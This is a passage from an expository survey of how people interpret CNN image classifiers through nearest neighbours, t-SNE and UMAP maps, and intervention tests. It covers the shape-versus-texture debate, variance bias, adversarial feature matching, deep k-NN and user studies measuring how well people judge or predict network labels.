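Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, also found that the last few layers encode much of a network's information about shape. A map of features from these layers might group images by shape even though the linear classifier mostly relies on texture.

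### The dispute over shape and texture

Later researchers have questioned whether cue-conflict images test shape and texture fairly. Style transfer applies the new texture to the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports an experiment that replaced this textured background with white and then gradually restored it. A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount of background restored.

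In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also object that the "texture" in these images often includes pieces of outline and colour. They add that people in the original study answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of making two cues conflict. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

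| Weakened cue | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Colour | 92% | 95% | 100% |

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The result for local shape is striking, but the texture result is less conclusive. By their own measurements, a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place, so the network could still have used it. They acknowledge that suppression is never complete and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

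In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the original scoring for considering only the 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000 classes. When they scored a group of convolutional networks on all the classes, the top answer matched the shape for only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture for 21%, so most answers matched neither. A ratio of shape to texture decisions doesn't show how few answers match either one, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%.

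Their own benchmark presents shape and texture in separate images, using classes that people and networks can recognise from one cue. A network's score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all the logits. On this measure, texture made up 0.49 of a ResNet-50's total score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The two figures are only partly comparable, because a network can recognise a texture by itself without preferring it when a shape is also present.

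The disagreement is about which changes to the images make a fair test. A neighbour search on ordinary photographs doesn't change the images, so it can't settle the question. The search is more informative if the query is a cue-conflict image. If the nearest neighbours of the cat with elephant skin are elephants, texture affects those distances more than shape does, though one would still need the logits to know how texture affects the decision.

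### Simple properties can dominate the distances

Even when the classifier needs two properties equally, one may take up far more of the feature space. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) demonstrated this with small fully connected networks. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network had to answer two yes-or-no questions about it. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs.

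They then measured how much of the variance in the last-layer features each answer explained. For a similar network, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy answer explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%.

These shares translate directly into distances. If a yes-or-no property is equally common in both forms and explains a share R of the variance, then

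average squared distance between inputs that differ in it / average squared distance between inputs that share it = (1 + R) / (1 − R)

The ratio is 3 for R = 0.5 and about 1.1 for R = 0.05. Inputs with different easy answers are therefore far apart, while inputs with different hard answers are barely farther apart than inputs with the same hard answer. A nearest-neighbour search would mostly match inputs on the easy answer.

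PCA has the same problem. The first two components showed two clean clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, with no visible trace of the answer to the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard question. t-SNE showed the hard question's answer somewhat more clearly, but not after the researchers added more easy questions to the task.

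Two causes explain most of the gap in variance between easy and hard properties. One is that networks usually learn easy properties first, and what they learn first tends to take up more variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways, so its variance can be spread over intermediate results. How common a property is also matters, as properties present in 10% of the training inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

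The effect also distorts comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis computes the distances between the same inputs in each of two networks and checks how well the two sets of distances agree. By this measure, two networks that had both learned hard properties could look less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave much the same result.

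The evidence for convolutional networks is more mixed. Lampinen and colleagues trained several to report an object's colour, texture and shape at once. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance after the final pooling step. In ResNets, shape did, although colour was still the easiest to learn. Both effects were weaker in the layer just before the outputs, and in a second task, with three objects per image, they had almost disappeared by that layer. A map of last-layer features therefore may not mainly show the simplest property, but the property that forms the clearest clusters is still not necessarily the most important to the output.

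One might object that this is not a bias, because the variance reflects real differences in how the network computes the two answers. The 2025 paper accepts much of this, but argues that the bias lies in the conclusions people draw when they treat variance as a sign of importance. Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem, because the small network has only two outputs. All but two directions in its last layer have no effect on those outputs, so equal weights would mostly amplify noise.

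### Different pictures with nearly the same features

People who read a row of neighbours usually assume that images with similar features have similar content. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed that a deliberate, barely visible change to an image can break this assumption by giving the image internal features that closely resemble those of a completely different one.

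Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, describe a simple way to do this with last-layer features. Starting from an image x₁ and a target image x₂, they search for the change δ to the pixels of x₁ that minimises

‖h(x₁ + δ) − h(x₂)‖

where h(x) is the feature vector of image x. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image tends to look almost identical to x₁, but its feature vector nearly matches that of x₂.

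If x₁ shows a leopard and x₂ a container ship, the nearest neighbours of the altered leopard image will be ships. The linear classifier receives only the feature vector, so it will also give the altered image nearly the same probabilities as the ship image. The row of ships would correctly show where the altered image lies in feature space, but a person would see nothing ship-like in the photograph.

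Similar effects occur when someone alters an image only to make the network choose a wrong class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the features of such images in the last convolutional layer with those of real photographs. Many of the altered images' features had moved away from their original class, and the great majority lay close to the class the attacker had chosen.

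These images show that pictures whose features are close together do not always look alike. The images come from a deliberate search, so they do not indicate how often unaltered photographs have misleading neighbours.

Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training largely restores the connection between similar features and similar appearance. This method trains the network on images altered by the small pixel changes that most increase its loss. With a ResNet-50 trained this way, they could match a target image's features only by changing the starting image a great deal, and the result then looked like the target. Neighbours from such a network are better evidence that images share visible content, but they can't explain the decisions of an ordinary network, which computes different features.

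### When the neighbours are the explanation

An ordinary network does not use the reference set to classify a new image, so deleting the stored images or shuffling their labels would leave the logits unchanged. The training images shaped the weights, but the nearest ones do not show how. The network does not use examples chosen by gradient similarity to classify the image either.

Nearest neighbours faithfully explain a classifier's decision if the classifier uses them to make it. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built such a classifier on top of an ordinary trained network. For each new image, it finds the nearest training images in every layer and checks how well each possible class agrees with their labels.

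Suppose the method finds five neighbours in each of three layers, and 13 of the 15 are leopards and two are jaguars. Two neighbours then have a label other than "leopard", and 13 have a label other than "jaguar". The method compares these counts with those for a separate set of correctly labelled images. If 40% of those images had at least two neighbours whose label differed from their own, "leopard" gets a score of 0.40. If only 1% had at least 13, "jaguar" gets 0.01. The method predicts "leopard", and the score of 0.40 indicates that this number of mismatches is not unusual. A low score for every class would be a warning that the training data offer little support for any answer. This use of a separate labelled set to judge how unusual a result is comes from a statistical framework called conformal prediction.

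Here the neighbours' labels determine the decision, and changing enough of them would change it. An explanation of the decision has to include all 15 neighbours, since five from the last layer would be only part of the vote. The neighbours show which training images supported the label, but not whether the network placed them near the query because of the coat, the outline or the grass. The explanation also applies only to the new classifier, whose answers can differ from those of the original network.

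### From a hunch to a tested claim

For an ordinary network, nearest neighbours and maps can suggest what a decision depends on. An intervention can test that suggestion by changing one thing, keeping the rest as constant as possible and measuring the effect on the logits.

| Hunch | Change | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on the background | Replace the background and keep the animal | The logit difference hardly changes |
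| It relies on the coat more than the outline | Put the coat on another animal's outline | The decision follows the outline |
| Two groups on a map matter to the decision | Move h from one group's average towards the other's | The logit differences hardly change |
| The training images taught it to use a cue | Remove the cue from those images and retrain | The new network still relies on the cue |

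If the neighbours of leopard photographs are various animals on yellow grass, one could test whether the network relies on the grass by replacing it with snow in 100 leopard photographs. Recording the difference between the "leopard" logit and the highest other logit is better than counting changed labels, because a background can matter without changing the label. The test also needs a control for traces of the editing, such as replacing the grass with grass from another photograph. If snow lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on average and the new grass lowers it by 1.8, most of the effect comes from the editing.

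Testing a group on a map is easier, because the last step of the network is linear. Let v be the average feature vector of the leopards in trees minus that of the leopards on the ground. Adding v to an image's features changes the logit difference between classes i and j by exactly (wᵢ − wⱼ) · v. In the three-coordinate example, suppose v = (0.1, −0.1, 2). Its length is about 2.0, so the two groups could form separate clusters on a map. But adding v changes the logit difference between "leopard" and "jaguar" by only 0.2, because almost all of v lies in a direction that doesn't affect that difference.

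Lampinen and colleagues used this kind of intervention on their small network. Moving the features along the direction for the easy answer could reverse that answer for every input without affecting the hard one. Moving them along the direction for the hard answer worked the same way and required a smaller shift. A property that has little effect on the distances between features can therefore be the easier one to reverse.

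A vector of averages can mix several properties, such as the tree and its green leaves. Editing the images can separate them, so the two kinds of test complement each other. Geirhos and colleagues retrained networks with paintings, and Rauber and colleagues did so with the edges of house numbers. Retraining tests what a network learns from a given set of images, but it is weaker evidence about the original network, because the new one may solve the task differently.

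A successful intervention can still leave out part of the explanation. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often use PCA or clustering to choose what to change, so they may never test a property that those methods miss. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other causes. If pushing the features far enough in the "grass" direction always produces "leopard", grass can influence the decision, but the coat may have a large influence too. Smaller changes, close to the differences between real photographs, give a better idea of how much each property normally contributes.

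## What people conclude from neighbours and maps

An intervention can show whether a network relies on the grass or the spotted coat, but many people draw conclusions from a row of neighbours or a map without running one. Several experiments have measured how good these conclusions are, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers asked people to do.

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a leopard "jaguar" because it relied on the leaves in the background. A viewer could recognise the leopard, predict the network's answer, or know the reason for that answer. A zoologist would recognise the leopard without knowing what the network will answer. Someone who has often watched the network fail on leafy photographs might predict the answer without knowing whether the leaves cause the failures.

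### Checking a label with neighbours

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared nearest neighbours with attribution heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to the predicted class. They recruited 320 people without special training. Each person saw a series of images, with a ResNet-34's label and confidence (the softmax probability) for each one, and decided whether the label was right.

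One group saw nothing else, a second also saw three nearest neighbours, and three more groups each saw one kind of heatmap. GradCAM computes its heatmap from gradients at the last convolutional layer, while Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the score of the predicted class. The third kind of heatmap marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier. At least 30 people tested each display, and each person answered 30 questions that counted towards the results.

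The three neighbours were the training images of the predicted class closest to the query in feature space. If the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, all three were lorikeets, even if other bee-eaters were closer. The row therefore couldn't show when an image's nearest neighbours belonged to another class. Every group also saw a definition of the predicted class and three sample images before each question.

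The researchers ran the experiment on ImageNet and on Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. For each dataset, they used 150 photographs that the network classified correctly, 150 that it misclassified and 150 adversarial images, all of which it also misclassified.

| Shown with the label | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
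| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or the noticeable-object heatmap. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%. All five groups beat that score on ImageNet, but none did on dog breeds.

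Neighbours seem to help when the viewer can see the relevant difference. Lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack, so three pictures of lorikeets are good evidence against the label. But when the network confuses two similar breeds, the neighbours may look almost identical to the query, and most people don't know which details to compare.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw neighbours answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps answered 68.0%. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the experts who saw neighbours did about as well as the untrained people who saw them. This is plausible, because the question was whether the photograph showed a lorikeet. The network's answer was already on the screen, so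 the experiment measured how well people judged the image, not whether they could predict the network's answer or knew the reasons for it.

### A push towards agreement

Participants in two later experiments answered the same yes-or-no question about photographs from CUB, a dataset covering 200 bird species. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested classifiers that use neighbours to predict labels. The simplest finds the 20 training images whose last-layer features have the highest cosine similarity to the query's and predicts their most common label.

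Two other classifiers take the 50 nearest images and reorder them by comparing patches. They divide each image into a 7 × 7 grid, score each pair of images by five matching pairs of patches, and take a vote among the top 20 images. People saw up to five neighbours from the predicted class, with boxes marking the matching patches for the patch-based classifiers. About 60 people tested each display on a pool of 300 correct and 300 incorrect labels.

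In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead changed which classes the neighbours came from. They showed 33 people five neighbours from the most likely class, and showed 27 others the nearest neighbour from each of the five most likely classes. Each person judged 30 images, again from a pool with equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels.

The table separates two abilities that an overall score combines. It leaves out the adversarial images.

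| Images | Shown with the label | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2021 | Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet, 2021 | Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% |
| Dog breeds, 2021 | Confidence only | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Dog breeds, 2021 | Three neighbours | 79.6% | 33.0% |
| Birds, 2022 | Confidence only | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Birds, 2022 | Up to five neighbours | about 96% | 33.2% |
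| Birds, 2022 | Neighbours with matching patches | 86.0% | 53.5% |
| Birds, 2023 | Five neighbours, most likely class | 91.0% | 22.3% |
| Birds, 2023 | One neighbour from each of five classes | 79.8% | 49.3% |

On dogs and birds, people who saw plain neighbours from the predicted class accepted more labels, both correct and incorrect. The search picks the images in that class most similar to the query, so the neighbours look convincing even when the class is wrong. In one case, the classifiers labelled a photograph of a phoebe "olive-sided flycatcher". All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw one version of the matching patches rejected it.

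In the 2022 experiment, the neighbours were part of the classifier's decision, so showing them explained it more faithfully than showing neighbours chosen afterwards. People who saw them still caught fewer wrong labels than people who saw only the confidence. This may be partly because the display left out the neighbours that voted for other classes. If 11 of the 20 neighbours were flycatchers and nine were phoebes, a person would see five flycatchers and a confidence of 55%, but no phoebes.

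Drawing boxes around matching patches helped people on birds. They answered 69.7% of the questions correctly with the better of the two patch methods, compared with 65.7% when they saw the same kind of neighbours without boxes. On ImageNet, the boxes had no significant effect. People who saw only the confidence did best, with 81.6% correct, while those who saw plain neighbours scored 75.8%.

This appears to contradict the 2021 finding that neighbours help on ImageNet. But Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen point out that each group in their experiment judged the answers of a different classifier on different images. Some classifiers may have made mistakes that were easier to spot. The 2021 comparison is cleaner because every group judged answers from the same network on the same pool of images.

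### When the network is usually right

All three experiments used far more wrong labels than these networks normally produce. This matters because a display can make people better at catching errors and worse at accepting correct labels. If a share w of the labels is wrong, a person's overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − w) · (share of correct labels accepted) + w · (share of wrong labels rejected)

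In the 2023 experiment, people who saw neighbours from five classes instead of one rejected 27 percentage points more of the wrong labels but accepted 11 points fewer of the correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%. The two displays would give equal accuracy if about 29% of the labels were wrong, and below that share, neighbours from a single class would give higher accuracy.

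The classifier in that experiment mislabels only 11.4% of the bird photographs. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as before, they would be right about 83% of the time with neighbours from one class and 76% with neighbours from five. They would be right 88.6% of the time if they accepted every label. Neighbours from five classes could still be the better choice if missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

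The dog experiment shows the same effect in reverse. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also estimated how accurate people would be on ordinary dog photographs, in which easy and hard cases occur at their usual rates. Neighbours then became the best display, with an estimated accuracy of 82.9%. An automatic rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.1%, better than people with any other display.

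The network classifies about 71% of ordinary dog photographs correctly with high confidence. People who saw neighbours accepted 97% of the labels on these images, while people who saw only the confidence accepted 87%. Seeing neighbours made people more likely to agree with the network, which hurt them in the first test but helped them here because the labels were correct.

### Predicting a baseball classifier

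In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whether neighbours help people predict a network's answer. They took the neighbours from a t-SNE map, so the experiment combined the two methods of inspection.

The classifier sorted photographs into "baseball" and "not baseball". Its 9,023 images included players, stadiums and baseball cards, and most of the others showed different sports. A convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with its last ten layers removed, turned each image into 4,096 numbers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then chose the label. The researchers used t-SNE to reduce the 4,096 numbers to two coordinates and took the four nearest images on the resulting map as neighbours.

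This choice adds a source of error, because some of the four pictures may not have been among the closest in the original features, which the random forest used.

The 149 participants, recruited online, each went through three blocks of 20 images. For each image, they first said whether it was about baseball, then predicted the classifier's answer and rated their confidence. Afterwards they learned what the classifier had answered. One group saw only the images throughout, while the other also saw the four neighbours in the second and third blocks.

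| Block | Correct predictions out of 20, image only | Correct predictions out of 20, neighbour group |
|---|---|---|
| First, no neighbours for either group | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The differences in the second and third blocks were statistically significant. But the researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right on exactly 14 of the 20 in each block, so a person who labelled every image correctly and always assumed the classifier would agree would have scored 14. By the third block, the neighbour group was only 0.3 above that score, and the other group was 1.2 below it. People clearly did better with neighbours than when guessing from the image alone, but the result is weak evidence that they had learned when the classifier fails.

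The neighbour group did better than the other group on images where most of the neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and worse where few did. People may have treated the four neighbours as votes, which would work only when the neighbours agreed with the classifier. The researchers had deliberately included many images with neighbours from the other class.

The neighbours also affected how people judged the images themselves. Before seeing any neighbours, the neighbour group labelled 98.9% of the images correctly. Their accuracy fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. For two images, 73% and 56% of the neighbour group gave the right label, compared with 99% of the other group.

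Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the images as the machine did, which they call "mechanomorphizing". A simpler possibility is that some people answered about the whole row of pictures instead of the one at the top. Either way, the same neighbours made people better at predicting the classifier but worse at judging the image. An experiment that measured only one of these effects would have been misleading about whether neighbours help.

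People shown neighbours were right more often but slightly less confident in their predictions (4.75 compared with 4.89 on a seven-point scale).

### Finding clusters and comparing distances

Experiments on maps have mostly tested whether people can see the structure of the data in them. In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people, mostly graduate students, to work with maps drawn by 12 methods from eight data sets. The points were grey, except for any that the task marked in red, and people answered by circling a group of points.

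The researchers compared each answer with the class labels and the distances in the original data. Precision is the share of the selected points that belong to the correct cluster, and recall is the share of the correct cluster that the person selected.

| Task | Highest precision | Average precision, all methods | Average recall, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select every cluster | UMAP, 89% | 69% | 67% |
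| Select the cluster that contains a marked point | UMAP, 86% | 67% | 74% |
| Select the cluster nearest to a marked one | UMAP, 44% | 32% | 60% |
| Select the densest cluster | t-SNLE, 41% | 29% | 46% |

t-SNLE is a linear version of t-SNE. Ordinary t-SNE was a close second to UMAP on the first two tasks, with a precision of 85% on both. People could therefore find clusters on a good map, but no method let them compare distances or densities reliably.

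Xia and colleagues expected PCA to be best for distance and density, but it wasn't. Its precision was 39% for distance and 34% for density, though its recall for distance was higher than UMAP's, at 74% against 54%. These results give only weak support to the advice of Jeon and colleagues to use PCA for judging distances by eye. Even if a projection preserves distances better than t-SNE does, a viewer may still choose the wrong cluster.

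The good results for clusters came under favourable conditions. Before the main experiment, 20 other people chose the best settings for each map, knowing how many classes it should show and how large they were. Someone exploring unfamiliar features has to choose the settings without this information. The researchers also picked data sets in which at least one method visibly separated the classes. The data sets were small, with 151 to 1,083 points, and none consisted of last-layer features from a convolutional network.

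People also preferred the maps with the clearest groups. When they ranked all 12 maps of each data set by how well each separated the clusters, UMAP scored 9.3 out of 12, t-SNE 8.6 and PCA 5.9. Xia and colleagues caution that if a map splits one real cluster in two, viewers could take both halves for correct clusters. People's preferences are therefore a poor way to detect the exaggerated gaps that t-SNE can produce.

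The cluster task is probably the most relevant to everyday use. Cashman and colleagues reviewed papers from four fields and found that researchers looked for clusters on maps but did not commonly measure distances or ask which cluster a single point belonged to.

A map of a network's features can also give clues about its errors. Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner (2022), in *Concept splatters*, used UMAP to map the features of a small fully connected network trained on ten classes of clothing. For each class, they calculated the share of images that lay closer to the centre of their own class than to that of any other. The correlation between this share and the network's accuracy on each class was 0.85 on the map and 0.91 in the full feature vectors.

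Shirts had the lowest accuracy and formed two regions on the map, one for long sleeves and one for short sleeves or none. Most of the errors were where these regions overlapped with T-shirts and pullovers. A viewer might therefore use such a map to predict which classes the network will confuse, but the correlations come from only ten classes, and the researchers did not test whether people could do this.

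### Points between clusters and points far from everything

Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding outliers, while Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot place a point extremely far from all the others. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an outlier. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) distinguishes data outliers, which resemble single-item clusters, from class outliers, which are items with the wrong label.

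A leopard photograph labelled "jaguar" is a class outlier. If its features are close to those of other leopards, a t-SNE map will probably place it among them, where its colour will differ from that of the surrounding points. Spotting it this way only requires the map to keep similar images together, which t-SNE and UMAP do fairly well. An X-ray in a collection of animal photographs is a data outlier, and t-SNE can't show how far it is from the rest.

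Xia and colleagues did not test either kind directly. In their closest task, people selected the cluster that contained a marked point. The marked points were difficult ones near the edge of a cluster, but all of them belonged to a cluster. The high scores for UMAP and t-SNE therefore show that people can often place a borderline point in the right group, but not that they would notice a point that belongs to no group.

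Both findings can therefore be true of the same map. If t-SNE had drawn the X-ray at the edge of the leopard cluster, a viewer could correctly assign nearly every borderline leopard to that cluster and wrongly assign the X-ray to it too.

The problem can also affect many points at once. In one example by Bergam and colleagues, outliers made up a third of the data, but t-SNE drew two well-separated clusters that showed no sign of them. A person could read that map correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the data.

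### Guessing the network's reasons

There is much less evidence that people can learn from these displays why a network produces its outputs. Grossmann and colleagues built an interactive tool that draws coloured regions around dense groups of related images on a UMAP map and shows example photographs from each region. They asked four people to explore maps with it for about 45 minutes each while thinking aloud. Three of them, a data scientist, a science communicator and an expert in multimedia search, explored the last-layer features of 50,000 ImageNet images from a convolutional network called Inception-V1. The fourth, a plant scientist, explored a collection of flowers.

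The science communicator, who had only basic knowledge of machine learning, noticed a small, isolated group of photographs of people holding fish. Earlier research had found that networks can recognise the tench, a fish that anglers often pose with, by the fingers around it, so the communicator had used the map to find a real shortcut.

According to the paper's summary, users could "effectively discover spurious learning strategies". This overstates the result, since one person found one shortcut that was already known. The experiment had no comparison group, and the researchers did not count how many of the participants' explanations were wrong. The group of fish photographs was also less isolated than it looked. It moved much closer to the other fish when the tool redrew the map using only a selected part of the data.

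Other explanations were plausible but untested. The science communicator thought that whales, sea lions and megaliths were close together because they have similar textures. The plant scientist suspected that the network relied too much on colour and camera angle and too little on how the flowers were arranged on the stem. Nobody changed the textures, colours or camera angles to see whether the network's output would change.

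Even for the fish, the map alone doesn't show whether the hands cause the network to answer "tench", because the photographs also share the fish, the pose and often the setting. In this case, earlier research supplied the missing evidence.

Glasgow and colleagues collected about 8,000 written comments in the baseball experiment. After the first block, people who were shown neighbours wrote more about the classifier, and people who weren't wrote more about equipment and uniforms. One participant, who was among the better predictors, concluded that the field and the uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves. The researchers analysed only part of the comments and did not check such beliefs against the features that the random forest used, so the comments can't show whether the beliefs were correct.

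Neighbours can offer a better clue to the cause of an error when the classifier uses them to choose the label. In one example from Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, the plain neighbour classifier labelled an ibex, a wild goat, "parachute". The neighbours were parachutes against a blue sky with clouds, like the sky behind the ibex. One of the patch-based classifiers compared mainly parts of the animal and gave the right answer. A viewer could reasonably suspect that the sky caused the error, and with better reason than for an ordinary network, because these neighbours determined the label. However, the experiment asked people only whether each label was right, so it did not measure how many would have identified the sky as the cause.

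A direct test would need a network for which researchers already know what it relies on. They could train one network on leopards that always stand on yellow grass and another on leopards with varied backgrounds, then edit the photographs to confirm that only the first network relies on the grass. People would see neighbours or a map from one of the two networks and say what it relies on. Without the second network, people who always answered "the grass" would be right without having learned anything from the display.
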